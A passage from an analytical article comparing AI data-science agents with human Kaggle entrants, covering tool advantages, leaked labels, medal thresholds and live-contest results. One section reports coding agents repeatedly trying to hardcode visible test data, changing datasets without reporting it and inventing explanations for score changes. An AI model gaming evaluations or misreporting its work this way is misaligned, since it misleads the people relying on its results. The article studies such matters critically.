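| BERT | 2018 | A language model pretrained on a large body of text, which entrants can adapt to a new task with few examples |
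| EfficientNet | 2019 | An image network pretrained on labelled photographs |
| AutoGluon | 2020 | Automatic training and combination of many standard models |

*Kaggle Chronicles* tracks this change in the code that entrants have published since 2015. XGBoost dominated from 2015 to 2017, and then LightGBM largely replaced it. Deep-learning libraries spread from 2018. Use of Transformers, a library of pretrained models with ready-made training code, grew quickly from 2020. AutoGluon and Optuna, which tunes a model's settings automatically, have become more common since 2022.

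The same history counts the techniques named in 4,419 write-ups, most of them by leading teams. EfficientNet and LightGBM are among the most frequent, along with combining several models and adding altered copies of the training examples. A mention doesn't prove that a technique helped, since teams also describe what failed. But the write-ups have made it widely known which techniques tend to win, and an agent's language model has probably absorbed much of that knowledge.

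How much newer tools help an entrant depends on the data. When Detecting Insults in Social Commentary ran in 2012, the usual approach was to count words and short character sequences and train a simple classifier on the counts. A routine solution today adapts a pretrained language model. In a 2013 contest on identifying birds from recordings, entrants typically had to design sound features by hand. An entrant today can turn each recording into a picture of its frequencies and adapt a pretrained image network. But in the tabular contest of May 2022, human teams already had XGBoost, LightGBM and AutoGluon, so an agent's tools are barely newer than theirs.

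Better tools help only agents that can use them. The bird contest has just 322 training recordings, which should favour pretrained networks. Yet of the five agents that Kulibaba and colleagues tested on it in 2025, none beat more than 9% of the human teams, and two never produced a valid entry. In *MLE-World*, some agents failed at the same contest because they repeatedly misread the data files.

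Results by type of contest also make it unlikely that GPT-4o won most of its medals simply by running a modern language model on an old text problem. Tools have changed most for text, but Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o won medals in only 1.2% of its attempts at text classification, compared with 18.8% for tabular data. These averages do mix old and newer contests, and the agent was weak.

### Seventeen golds in one contest

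MLE-bench kept the original test set for four contests, including Insults. In that contest, an agent trains on the same 3,947 comments as the human teams and predicts labels for the same 2,235 test comments, so an easier test set can't explain a good result.

*MLE-World* (October 2026) compared plain AIDE with five variants that used a "world model", trained to predict a program's output without running it. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, wrote the code, and a second model reviewed it. Each of the six agents made three eight-hour attempts at the contest, and 17 of the 18 entries reached gold.

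The world model may have helped, because its training data included 31,255 programs written for this contest, but it wasn't needed for gold. Plain AIDE didn't use it and also won gold all three times.

The small field matters more. The leaderboard has only 50 teams, so fifth place earns gold and an entry has to beat 90% of the field. In a contest with 1,221 teams, it would have to beat about 99%. By that standard, only an entry that beat all 50 teams would earn gold here. At least one of the six agents beat them all in each of its three attempts, since its average leaderboard percentile was 100.0. The size of the field therefore explains why gold was within reach, but not why some entries beat every human team. A field of 50 may also have included few strong competitors.

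Later language models could explain those top scores. They have already been trained on a great deal of English text, which is especially valuable with fewer than 4,000 labelled comments. The 2018 contest on toxic comments is a useful comparison because the task is similar and MLE-bench again uses the original test labels. That contest closed in March, seven months before Google released BERT, so its human teams also lacked that generation of language models.

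| | Insults | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Year closed | 2012 | 2018 |
| Training comments | 3,947 | 159,571 |
| Teams | 50 | 4,539 |
| Golds in 18 entries | 17 | 0 |
| Share of teams beaten, average for each agent | 81 to 100% | 7 to 21% |

The same six agents did far worse in the toxic-comment contest, so access to newer language models wasn't enough by itself. The human teams of 2018 had better tools than those of 2012, such as pretrained word representations and mature neural-network libraries. There were also far more teams, and they had 40 times as much labelled data, which reduces the value of pretraining. The agents' limits contributed too. Kulibaba and colleagues' own agent beat 88% of teams there with real Kaggle submissions, while the other four agents they tested beat 26 to 47%.

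Contamination is also possible, although a model this small is unlikely to have memorised 2,235 labels and then written them into a program. It could have remembered a good approach from the contest, but it could also have learned one elsewhere, since many tutorials cover standard methods for classifying short comments. Contamination would more plausibly come from a downloaded language model whose training data included the test comments and their labels.

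The medal counts don't show which kind of model the winning programs trained. If they used word counts and a simple classifier, as an entrant could have done in 2012, later language models didn't contribute to the golds. The researchers plan to release their collection of programs, including the 31,255 for this contest. Someone could sort those 31,255 by whether they load a pretrained language model, run the working ones and compare their test scores with the gold threshold. That would be an easy and fairly direct way to estimate what the newer models contributed.

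Until then, the most likely explanation is a small, early field combined with better text models. The 17 golds are weak evidence that a 9-billion-parameter model matches the best human competitors, because the same agents won no golds in 12 of the study's 17 contests.

### Contests from 2024 and 2025

If newer tools give agents much of their advantage, the advantage should shrink in recent contests. To compare agents with human entrants more fairly, Kulibaba and colleagues included 11 contests from 2024 and 2025 in Kompete-bench, alongside 15 older ones from MLE-bench Lite. Human entrants in the 11 recent contests had almost the same tools and libraries as the agents. In one of these contests, entrants had to find personal information in student essays, and in another they had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer.

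The researchers gave five agents six hours per contest on one GPU and ran each three times. Four agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ML-Master used DeepSeek-R1. None won a medal in the recent contests. The table gives the average share of human teams that each agent beat, calculated from the published results for each contest. An agent that never produced a valid entry in a contest gets a zero for that contest.

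| Agent | 15 older contests | 11 recent contests | Recent contests without a valid entry | Recent contests, valid entries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KompeteAI | 47.6% | 14.0% | 4 | 22.0% |
| ML-Master | 41.2% | 10.7% | 3 | 14.8% |
| MLE-STAR | 37.3% | 8.9% | 4 | 14.0% |
| R&D-Agent | 35.0% | 6.8% | 5 | 12.5% |
| AIDE | 25.9% | 3.1% | 9 | 17.0% |

Some of these averages differ from those in the paper's summary, but the fall is large in both. The most noticeable difference is for AIDE, which the summary puts at 32.5% on the older contests.

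Failed entries account for some of the gap between the older and recent contests. In three of the recent contests, none of the five agents produced a valid entry, which suggests a shared obstacle, perhaps in how Kaggle required entrants to submit. But in the recent contests where KompeteAI had a valid entry, it beat only 22% of teams, compared with 51% in the older ones.

The older contests are also easier, as all 15 come from MLE-bench's low-complexity group. The researchers describe the recent contests as having high prizes and strong engagement. The smallest recent contest had 833 teams, and five of the older ones had fewer. Prize money and larger fields would make a high rank harder to reach even if tools had never changed.

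Contamination could also widen the gap, because the models had more opportunity to learn solutions to the older contests. Re-splits can't explain the gap, because Kompete-bench uses Kaggle's own scoring for both groups. For contests that were still running, it uses the public leaderboard.

The older group offers a rough way to separate age from difficulty. Three of its contests date from 2020 to 2022, when human teams already had most of the tools in the first table. If newer tools were the main reason for the agents' success, they should have done much worse in these three than in the other 12:

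| Group of contests | KompeteAI | Average of all five agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 older contests, before 2020 | 47.8% | 38.9% |
| Three older contests, 2020 to 2022 | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 11 recent contests, 2024 and 2025 | 14.0% | 8.7% |

The agents did slightly worse in the three later contests, but not nearly as badly as in the recent group. This suggests that difficulty and stronger competition explain more of the fall than tools do. The evidence is weak because there are only three contests, and two of them are tabular contests from the same series.

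Kulibaba and colleagues also switched off KompeteAI's search for research papers and winning solutions to similar contests, which supplies some of the know-how built up over the years. The share of teams it beat then fell by 2.6 percentage points in the older contests and 2.4 in the recent ones. They emphasise that the relative loss was greater in the recent contests, but the absolute losses were almost equal. Looking up later ideas evidently wasn't the main source of its success in old contests, although its language model may already have known many of those ideas.

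Luo and colleagues found that such know-how helped their agent in a 2024 contest to predict which small molecules bind to certain proteins. With its knowledge base, the agent found two papers on predicting how drugs bind to their targets and built a neural network based on them. It scored 0.39, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.19 without the knowledge base. Both papers came out before the contest, so human entrants could have read them too. But the knowledge base focuses on papers from the last three years, which no entrant in a 2013 contest could have read. The researchers report only raw scores for this contest and the other 2024 contest they tested, so these results can't be compared with those of human entrants.

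These agents won nothing in the contests of 2024 and 2025, but all of them are now well behind the best, so current agents might do better.

The harder contests in MLE-bench offer better evidence about current agents. The leading system of October 2026 won medals in 62.2% of the high-complexity contests, all of which closed in 2019 or later. Most of these contests involve images, and their human teams already had pretrained image networks. The agents' networks are newer and better, and the other problems with retroactive medals remain, but both sides had the basic technique. Newer tools therefore seem unlikely to account for most of the medals that the best agents now win.

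### Why complexity labels don't solve the problem

Chan and colleagues account for the advantage of newer tools with complexity labels, which reflect what an engineer today would find hard. A contest that was hard in 2013 but is routine now should therefore count as low-complexity.

Complexity labels help a reader see whether an agent wins its medals mainly on easy problems, but they don't change what the agent has to do to win one. The Insults contest is labeled low-complexity, yet an agent still gets gold there for matching the fifth-best score of 2012. The overall medal rate counts that medal the same as one from a hard contest in 2023. To correct for better tools, the builders would have to raise the old thresholds, which would require knowing how well the same human teams would do with today's tools.

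For each contest, Chan and colleagues also plotted the share of attempts that won a medal against the closing date. Models from 2024 won medals in contests from 2013 to 2022 but struggled in later ones. An advantage from newer tools would produce this pattern, but so would harder contests, and the researchers note that the later contests are often harder. Less contamination in the later contests could also contribute. A more informative plot would use current agents and compare contests of similar difficulty, type of data and field size. With only 75 contests, few would match on all three.

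### How to measure the effect

The most direct experiment would be to run the same agent twice on each contest, once with current tools and once with only the software and pretrained models available when the contest was held. Everything else would stay the same, including the test data and the time limit. The difference in medal rate would show how much later software and models contributed.

Some contests had disclosure deadlines that could serve as a cutoff for an agent's tools. In Predicting Molecular Properties, teams had to disclose any external data or pretrained models on the forum by 21 August 2019, a week before the final deadline. Evaluators could limit an agent to the external data and pretrained models that teams had disclosed by then.

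The restriction would be hard to enforce completely. Old libraries may not run on current GPUs, and an agent's language model would still have been trained on text about later ideas. The agent could use old software to write a newer kind of neural network, though it would have to train the network from scratch. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of later software and pretrained models, but not of later ideas.

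Another approach is to have people enter old contests with today's tools. Researchers could recruit engineers who don't know a contest, give them a day and the same files as the agent, and bar them from looking up its solutions. If most of them reached the gold threshold in the Insults contest, an agent's gold there would show ordinary competence by today's standards rather than exceptional skill. People already submit late entries to old contests on Kaggle, but many will have read the winning solutions first, so their scores would overstate the effect of better tools.

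Neither Chan and colleagues nor Kulibaba and colleagues ran either experiment, but two results described earlier give partial answers. GPT-4o won medals about as often without a GPU as with one. Adapting large pretrained networks is much slower without a GPU, so those networks probably didn't account for many of its medals.

In Tan, Chin and Zhang's tests on old tabular contests, AutoGluon matched AIDE and on average beat more than half of the human teams. Many of those teams probably had XGBoost or LightGBM, so automating the routine steps can help a lot even on tabular data.

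Benchmark builders could publish the score of a routine modern solution next to each contest's medal thresholds. This solution could be AutoGluon for tabular data and a pretrained network with default settings for text and images. If the routine solution also wins a medal, the agent's medal is not evidence of skill beyond choosing and running a standard tool.

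## What does crossing an old medal threshold measure?

Crossing an old medal threshold shows that an agent scored at least as well as one particular human team had when the contest closed. How impressive that is depends heavily on the contest, even if the agent's test data are exactly as hard as the original. An agent that beats seven-eighths of the human teams wins no medal in one contest but would earn bronze in another just by matching the median team. In at least two contests, human entrants who already had the answers may have set the gold threshold.

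### Ties and crowded leaderboards

Aerial Cactus Identification asked entrants to say whether an aerial photograph contains a cactus, and scored them by ROC-AUC. According to *MLE-World*, 150 of the 1,221 teams had a perfect score of 1.0, so gold, silver and bronze all require 1.0. An entry that scores 0.99996 wins no medal, even though it beats 87.7% of the teams and ranks a photograph without a cactus above one with a cactus in only about four of every 100,000 pairs.

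Kaggle's own rules award medals by place, so a perfect score would not have guaranteed one. A field of 1,221 teams has 122 medal places, 12 of them gold. No matter how Kaggle ordered the tied teams, 28 of those with a perfect score must have finished below the last bronze place. MLE-bench compares scores instead of places, so any agent with a perfect score gets gold.

Other leaderboards have few exact ties at the top, but the gaps between scores are very small. The table combines the thresholds that Fang and colleagues list with the field sizes from *MLE-World*. Higher scores are better in all six contests.

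| Contest | Teams | Median | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial Cactus | 1,221 | 0.9991 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Toxic comments | 4,539 | 0.9808 | 0.9864 | 0.9867 | 0.9874 |
| Tabular Playground, December 2021 | 1,189 | 0.9534 | 0.9566 | 0.9566 | 0.9566 |
| Tabular Playground, May 2022 | 1,152 | 0.9727 | 0.9982 | 0.9982 | 0.9982 |
| English text normalisation | 261 | 0.9904 | 0.9904 | 0.9914 | 0.9972 |
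| Russian text normalisation | 163 | 0.9759 | 0.9759 | 0.9823 | 0.9901 |

In the toxic-comment contest, the last gold medal went to rank 19 and the last bronze to rank 453, but the score thresholds for the two medals differ by only 0.001. An agent could move from no medal to gold there with an improvement that few users of the model would notice.

OpenAI lists this contest and the two Tabular Playground contests as having "crowded" leaderboards, with very little difference between the top score and the median. That description fits the May 2022 contest less well, because the median team was well behind the leaders. Only the top of that leaderboard is crowded, where the three medal thresholds are the same to four decimal places.

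In the text normalisation contests, which involve converting written text to its spoken form, many mid-ranked teams have nearly the same score. In the English contest, bronze extends to rank 100 of 261, and the median is around rank 131. The scores at those two ranks are practically equal, perhaps because many teams submitted the output of the same public notebook. An agent that does no better than the median team therefore gets a bronze medal.

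### Thresholds that leaks may have set

In Leaf Classification, gold requires a log loss of zero, which 24 of the 1,596 teams achieved. To score zero, a model must give the right species a probability of practically 100% for every leaf.

The contest's test answers were probably public. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *One-hundred plant species leaves data set* (2012) contains 16 labelled samples from each of 100 species, with measurements of shape, margin and texture. HeroX's *Leaf Classification* describes a contest with the same three kinds of measurement and 99 species. Sixteen samples from each of 99 species make 1,584, exactly the total of the contest's 990 training leaves and 594 test leaves. The contest almost certainly used this dataset with one species left out. An entrant could have matched the test leaves to the public file and copied the species names.

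That any of the 24 teams did so is an inference. In *Leaderboard performance*, a forum thread about a contest on another site, DrivenData, one entrant suspects the same explanation for the leader's log loss of zero. The entrant's reason is that the contest also used UCI data.

Entrants can also work out the test labels from the scores they receive. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) did this in the first stage of a cancer-screening contest, reaching a log loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 teams without training a classifier. Log loss can't go below zero, so the three teams ahead must also have had 0.00000. But this method recovers only the labels used to compute the scores an entrant sees. The Leaf threshold comes from the private leaderboard, so copied labels are a more likely explanation there.

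Honest entrants could have scored zero too. If a model ranks the right species first for every leaf, the entrant can get a log loss of zero by replacing each top probability with 1. This is a gamble, because a single wrong leaf then carries an enormous penalty. A model that picks the wrong species for one leaf in 300, with independent errors, has a 14% chance of getting all 594 original test leaves right and a 72% chance of getting all 99 right in MLE-bench's new test set. With almost 1,600 teams, some could easily have succeeded, so the zeros don't prove that anyone copied labels. An agent's gold would also depend partly on whether it took the gamble, which has little to do with how good its model is.

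The thresholds in Random Acts of Pizza, the contest on requests for free pizza, look more suspicious. The metric was again ROC-AUC:

| Position among 462 teams | Score |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.5996 |
| Rank 100 (bronze) | 0.6921 |
| Rank 50 (silver) | 0.7648 |
| Rank 10 (gold) | 0.9791 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so most teams found the task very hard. The score rises by 0.07 between ranks 100 and 50, then by 0.21 between ranks 50 and 10. A jump that large suggests the leaders had information that the others lacked or chose not to use.

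The leaked column in MLE-bench's files holds the username of the person who gave the pizza, where known. If the human teams' files had the same column, some of the leaders probably used it. Entrants might also have looked up the outcomes on Reddit, where the requests were public. Both explanations are inferences. The column alone doesn't fully explain the threshold, because OpenAI says the column allows perfect prediction, and tenth place scored only 0.979.

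The agents in *MLE-World* won medals with 14 of their 18 entries in this contest, but no golds. Reaching the 0.979 needed for gold probably requires exploiting the leak, which takes hardly any modelling. A gold medal is therefore more likely to show that an agent used the leak than that it is good at machine learning. OpenAI recommends dropping the contest in its list of known faults, which doesn't include Leaf Classification.

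### Which contests supply the medals

*MLE-World* includes the most detailed published breakdown of where an agent's medals come from. The breakdown covers 306 final entries that the six agents from the previous section made in 17 low-complexity contests. These entries won 67 medals, including 31 golds. Twelve contests produced no gold, and nine of those produced no medal. The Insults contest produced 17 of the 31 golds.

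Medals of any colour were almost as concentrated. Insults, Pizza and a contest on transparent conductors accounted for 46 of the 67, and all three had fewer than 1,000 teams. Across the seven contests of that size, 37% of entries won a medal, compared with 11% in the ten larger ones.

The medal rules explain some of this difference. Bronze goes to the top 22% in Pizza, but only the top 10% in a field of 1,000 or more. Field size can't be the whole explanation, because the other four small contests produced just one medal between them.

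The choice of measure can also change which agent looks better, as the opening section mentioned for plain AIDE and the Fusion variant. The full figures for their 51 attempts each are:

| | Plain AIDE | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medals | 6 | 3 |
| Medals of any colour | 11 | 11 |
| Attempts with no valid entry | 11 | 2 |
| Average percentile, all attempts | 36.9 | 47.2 |
| Average percentile, valid entries only | 47.0 | 49.1 |

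Plain AIDE wins more golds than Fusion, but the two have the same medal rate. Fusion's average percentile is 10.4 points higher before rounding, mostly because plain AIDE's failed attempts count as zero. Among valid entries, Fusion leads by only about two points.

The researchers use this case to argue for scoring by percentile rather than medals. It shows that medal counts can hide a large difference in reliability, but it doesn't establish which agent is better. The agents differ by three golds, and the percentile gap wasn't stable: in separate 12-hour runs, Fusion's lead fell to 2.1 points, with a standard error of 3.1.

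### Other ways to score an agent

Leaderboard percentile, which some researchers call the percentage of humans beaten, is the most common alternative to medals:

percentile = 100 × (entries with a worse score) / (all entries)

Percentile is based on the whole leaderboard, so it can separate agents in contests where almost none of them win medals. In the English text normalisation contest, only one of the 18 *MLE-World* entries won a medal, but the six agents' average percentiles ranged from 2.9 to 53.9.

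Its main weakness is that equal improvements in score can have very unequal effects. *MLE-World* gives an example from the same contest, where an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th. That jump seems largely justified, since the error rate falls from 3.6% to 1.0%. In Aerial Cactus, a clearer case, going from the median score of 0.9991 to 0.99996 gains almost 38 percentile points, but going from there to a perfect score gains none, because tied teams don't count as beaten. Counting half of the tied teams as beaten would put a perfect score at about the 94th percentile.

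Percentile also counts teams that made no serious attempt. Suppose a contest has 2,000 teams, and 800 of them upload only the example submission. An agent whose score would rank 600th beats 70% of the field but only half of the 1,200 teams that tried. Medals have the same problem, since removing the 800 teams would move the last bronze from rank 200 to rank 120.

These casual entrants are hard to identify. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) reports that Novices and Contributors, then Kaggle's two lowest tiers, were the largest groups in a contest to predict buildings' energy use, and that about 90% of them won no medal. But only the top 10% of that field could win one, so these entrants did roughly as well as the field as a whole. Removing teams that never beat the example submission would filter out casual entrants better than removing people with a low tier.

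A normalised score avoids ranks and measures how far an agent has moved from a trivial entry towards gold. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* defines it as

normalised score = 100 × (s − s₀) / (s_gold − s₀)

Here s is the agent's score, s₀ is the score of an entry that does nothing useful, and s_gold is the gold threshold. The normalised score is 0 for a do-nothing entry and 100 for one at the gold threshold, whether higher or lower raw scores are better. Upgini's *MLE-Bench Tabular Leaderboard* also uses a normalised score instead of medals, to compare contests whose raw scores have different scales.

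This measure rises smoothly with small improvements, but the same value means different things in different contests. The next table applies the formula to human scores, with s₀ set to 0.5 for ROC-AUC and 4.60 for the leaf contest, which is the log loss from giving all 99 species the same probability.

| Contest | Median team | Bronze threshold | Silver threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 98.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
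| Leaf classification | 97.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Random Acts of Pizza | 20.8 | 40.1 | 55.3 |

In the first two contests, a normalised score of 98 is ordinary. In Pizza, a silver-winning team scores only 55, because the suspicious gold threshold stretches the scale. An average across contests therefore depends heavily on which contests it includes. The best average in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, over ten contests, was 94.7, which is lower than the median human team would have scored in the toxic-comment contest. The agents also received their test score after each of 100 attempts, and the average uses the best of those scores.

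Fang and colleagues warn that old leaderboards may no longer reflect what people can do, and they also ranked agents against each other. Their agent had an average rank of 1.43 across 21 contests, compared with 2.36 for AIDE. Average rank avoids the problems with human thresholds because it doesn't compare agents with people, but an agent's average rank can change whenever someone adds another agent.

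None of these measures corrects a leaderboard distorted by leaks. Researchers could at least publish an agent's raw score for each contest beside the median and the medal thresholds, so that readers can see whether a medal reflects a wide margin or a difference in the fourth decimal place.

### Seven golds and the Grandmaster title

A person needs five golds to become a Grandmaster. Across 75 contests, that is a gold rate of only 6.7%, so an agent can pass the mark, as o1-preview did with seven golds, while failing at most of the contests it enters. An agent can also pass it without the harder contests, as the one Fang and colleagues built in 2025 did by winning six golds from 21 low-complexity contests.

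A person also chooses which contests to enter, while an agent gets the ones that the benchmark's builders selected. This puts the agent at a disadvantage in one way, because a specialist in images can avoid contests on sound or text, but an agent has to attempt all 15 types of problem in MLE-bench. It also helps the agent, because the builders favoured contests with clear instructions and clean data, and they rated 22 of the 75 contests low in complexity.

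Some Kaggle contests award no medals, including Playground contests such as Leaf Classification and the two Tabular Playground contests, so an agent's golds in them would not have counted. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, 2024) reports nine gold-level results for Huawei's Agent K, but only four were in contests that award medals, one short of the five golds required to become a Kaggle Grandmaster.

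There is also no limit on how many entries can win gold against a frozen leaderboard. If the 18 entries that won 17 golds in the Insults contest had competed as separate teams against the original 50, the field would have had 68 teams and only six golds. The human teams might also have responded by improving their own entries, as rivals can in the live contests where people earn the Grandmaster title.

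Chan and colleagues showed how demanding a medal rate of 100% would be by pointing to the nine people who had won medals in 75 different contests by October 2024. No agent has reached that rate, and the best result of October 2026 corresponds to about 59 medals out of 75. More importantly, a person's medal total can't be compared directly with an agent's medal rate, because the total leaves out every contest the person entered without winning a medal. Someone with 75 medals from 150 contests has a medal rate of 50%, which is lower than the best agent's even though the total is higher.

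Comparing medal rates would be more informative. In the energy contest, about a third of the 29 Grandmasters who took part won a medal. The best agent's medal rate is 78.2%, more than twice as high. This does not show that the agent is better than a typical Grandmaster, because the Grandmaster rate comes from a single contest with a demanding bronze threshold, and some of the 29 may have made little effort.

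Researchers could use Kaggle's archive to extend the comparison to all 75 contests in MLE-bench. For each contest, they would count how many of the entrants who were already Grandmasters reached the benchmark's thresholds, including in contests that gave no medals. The Grandmasters would still have chosen which contests to enter, but this would give a human medal rate on the same problems, which no published study seems to provide.

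## How do agents fare in contests that are still running?

Agents have ranked highly in the few live Kaggle contests with detailed public accounts, but in the most successful cases a person was directing them. Only one agent, CoMind, appears to have both a retroactive medal rate and a set of live results. It won medals in 36% of MLE-bench's old contests and ranked high enough for a medal in all eight live contests it entered. Those leaderboards were still changing, so the ranks don't show that it would have finished with eight medals.

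Many human entrants in live contests now use AI, so an agent that beats them hasn't necessarily beaten unaided people.

### What a live contest fixes

In a live contest, Kaggle scores every entry on the same hidden test data with its own grader, so nobody has to re-split the data or rewrite the metric. All entrants face the same deadline and can use the same published software and pretrained models. The winners haven't explained their methods yet, so an agent can't have learned them in training. Medals depend on an entry's rank in the current contest rather than on old scores, so even a perfect score doesn't guarantee one. Human teams can also respond to a strong entry by improving their own. Pinchuk's tests on recent contests avoided published solutions too, but they compared models only with each other.

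Entrants in a live contest can differ in computing power and human help. One may have a single GPU and another a cluster, and an "agent" entry may involve anything from one instruction to months of supervision. An agent that joins late can also build on notebooks other entrants have shared, as a late human entrant can.

Each contest also happens only once, so a researcher can't run five agents through it three times each or test next year's model against the same competitors.

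### First place with three models and an expert

The highest documented rank is first place, in Kaggle's March 2026 Playground contest. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026) describes how Chris Deotte won it with GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Entrants had to predict which customers would leave a telecoms company. The three models wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The winning entry combined 150 of the resulting prediction models in four layers, each building on the output of the one before.

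Deotte guided the language models through a method that Kaggle Grandmasters had already written down. The language models explored the data, built simple models, created better input variables and then combined the strongest models. Some prompts were quite specific. In one, Deotte asked for a complete program to train XGBoost on several splits of the data and save its predictions.

NVIDIA's forum announcement credits the entry with "a gold medal". Playground contests don't normally award medals, so this probably just means first place.

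The win shows that an expert using agents can win a live contest, but it doesn't show how the agents would have ranked alone. AIDE could already write up to 500 scripts in a day in 2024, so the number of experiments is less remarkable than it sounds. Deotte's judgement about what to try and what to combine may have mattered more, but measuring how much would require a run without that guidance.

### When agents write the code and people decide

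Two other entrants describe a similar division of labour in much longer contests. In *I Stopped Coding for 11 Weeks — and Still Placed 3rd on Kaggle*, the blogger darragh (2026) describes entering a contest to translate 4,000-year-old Akkadian tablets into English and finishing third out of about 3,000 with one teammate. Kaggle awards gold medals down to rank 16 in a field of that size.

Claude Code did all of darragh's programming, but it needed a lot of direction. Between 9 January and 21 March, darragh sent about 10,600 messages, roughly 150 a day, and the agent produced about 267,000. These totals include some work on other projects. darragh chose which data to extract, which sources to trust and when to retrain. Without guidance, the agent often made plausible but poor choices, such as using a text-matching library 100 times slower than the alternative. Some of the gains came from knowing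 the contest well. Broken tablets leave gaps in the text, and using the right markers for them raised the team's score by two points and put it in the top 20.

The other account, Lukyanenko's *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, describes a three-month contest on predicting the geology around oil and gas wells. Lukyanenko's team came 93rd out of more than 6,000 and earned a silver medal in the live contest. Agents wrote essentially all of Lukyanenko's code, while Lukyanenko chose what to try next.

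The agents made some basic mistakes. Claude Code repeatedly tried to hardcode the three test wells that entrants could see, which would have been useless because Kaggle replaces them with hidden wells for scoring. A similar shortcut can earn a gold medal in the MLE-bench contests with leaked answers. Agents also changed datasets without reporting it and invented explanations for changes in the score.

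| Entrant | Contest | Rank | What the person did | Scale of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deotte, with three models | Customer churn | 1st | Set the method and guided each stage | 850 experiments |
| darragh and a teammate, with Claude Code | Akkadian translation | 3rd of about 3,000 | Chose data, methods and checks | About 277,000 messages over ten weeks |
| Lukyanenko's team, with Claude Code and Codex | Well geology | 93rd of more than 6,000 | Chose approaches | Three months |

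These ranks belong to people working with agents, so they can't confirm or refute the medal rate of an agent working alone. They also come from people who did well, and entrants who relied on agents and finished in the bottom half are less likely to publish an account.

### One agent with both kinds of result

CoMind needs much less human involvement. It consists of cooperating agents that all run on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. Some read public notebooks and discussions and propose ideas, up to four write code in parallel, and another scores the results on data held back from training. The system gets 24 hours per contest, with 32 processor cores and one GPU.

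To test the agent on old contests, the developers built MLE-Live, which adds public material to MLE-bench's 75 contests. *CoMind* reports that this material includes 15,733 notebooks and 12,951 discussions, all posted before the contests' deadlines. The agent can read roughly what human entrants could read at the time, but not the winners' later write-ups. The deadline cutoff can't remove anything o4-mini learned in training. Seven of the older contests have no notebooks, so the agent gets less help there.

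CoMind won medals in 27 of the 75 contests (36.0%), at an average model cost of about $32 per contest. The developers then entered it in eight contests that were still running in 2025 and uploaded its predictions to Kaggle. The last column of the table shows which medal, if any, each rank would earn under MLE-bench's rules, whether or not the contest offered medals.

| Live contest | Rank | Teams | Top | Medal at that rank |
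|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground, September 2025 | 4 | 1,966 | 0.2% | Gold |
| Impostor Hunt (spotting fake texts) | 26 | 1,037 | 2.5% | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm (brain scans) | 35 | 788 | 4.4% | Silver |
| MABe (animal behaviour) | 3 | 51 | 5.9% | Gold |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | 9.8% | Silver |
| ARIEL 2025 (astronomy) | 90 | 827 | 10.9% | Bronze |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | 11.9% | Silver |
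| DIG4BIO (chemical spectra) | 22 | 167 | 13.2% | Silver |

All eight of CoMind's ranks were high enough for a medal, and it beat 92.6% of entrants on average. If its chance of a medal had been 36% in each contest, it would reach that standard in all eight only about once in 3,500 tries, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the gap.

The most obvious alternative explanation for CoMind's high ranks is their timing. CoMind's developers recorded them while the contests were running, so human teams could still overtake it. In the molecular contest, the leading score kept improving well after the first week. MABe had only 51 teams when CoMind was third, which may mean the contest had just begun. The ranks also come from the public leaderboards, not the private ones that decide medals.

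The choice of contests may have helped too. CoMind's developers chose which live contests to enter, whereas MLE-bench has a fixed set of 75, including some with faulty files. Three of the eight live contests had fewer than 200 teams, and under the medal rules a larger share of teams wins medals in small contests. If every contest had required a place in the top 10%, CoMind would have met the standard in five of the eight (63%), still well above its retroactive rate.

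Public notebooks probably contributed a lot to CoMind's ranks. In Impostor Hunt, CoMind ranked 26th without beating the best public notebook. Submitting that notebook unchanged would have earned at least as high a rank, enough for silver. CoMind beat the best public notebook in five of the eight contests, so it often added something of its own. But even in those five, part of its rank may reflect what other entrants had already worked out.

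But giving an agent notebooks doesn't guarantee a better result. In a smaller experiment on 20 low-complexity contests, CoMind's developers gave every agent o4-mini and five hours. CoMind beat 66.8% of human entrants on average, compared with 51.2% for plain AIDE. AIDE did no better when it could read one popular notebook for each new draft (46.9%) or search the leading notebooks and discussions (51.0%). CoMind, however, did worse without public material, partly because it produced fewer valid entries.

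In the live Impostor Hunt contest, the dataset was so small that CoMind had only ten examples for validation. Its validation accuracy reached 100% within seven hours, after which it could no longer tell which changes helped. Votes didn't help it find good notebooks either, because many popular ones just combined or reused the output of stronger solutions.

CoMind's results conflict with those of Kulibaba and colleagues, whose agents won fewer medals under real Kaggle scoring than on MLE-bench and none in the recent contests of Kompete-bench. Kulibaba's team attributes its own agent's poor results in recent contests partly to human teams' use of wider resources, such as external datasets and synthetic data. CoMind could draw on some of that work through public notebooks. Its developers also chose different contests and recorded its ranks before those contests ended.

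Testing whether retroactive medal rates predict live results would require entering several agents with different medal rates in the same live contests, rather than just one. If the agent with the highest retroactive rate also tended to finish highest, the benchmark would at least rank agents correctly, even if its medal rates didn't match the live ones. No such test seems to exist, and the best agents of autumn 2026 appear to have no published live results. In the meantime, CoMind's developers could report how its eight entries finished on the private leaderboards.

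### What a contest organiser found

DrivenData, which runs data-science contests, has tested agents in a way that falls between a live entry and a re-split. Clark's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* describes how the agents received the same materials as human entrants and had their results placed on the site's existing leaderboards. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.5 and Codex on GPT-5.2-Codex, and newer models have since overtaken both. Each agent had 24 hours and a mid-range GPU. When an agent stopped early, the testers told it to continue but gave no technical advice.

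The table gives the rank of the entry each agent chose, with the rank of its best entry in brackets.

| Contest | Teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
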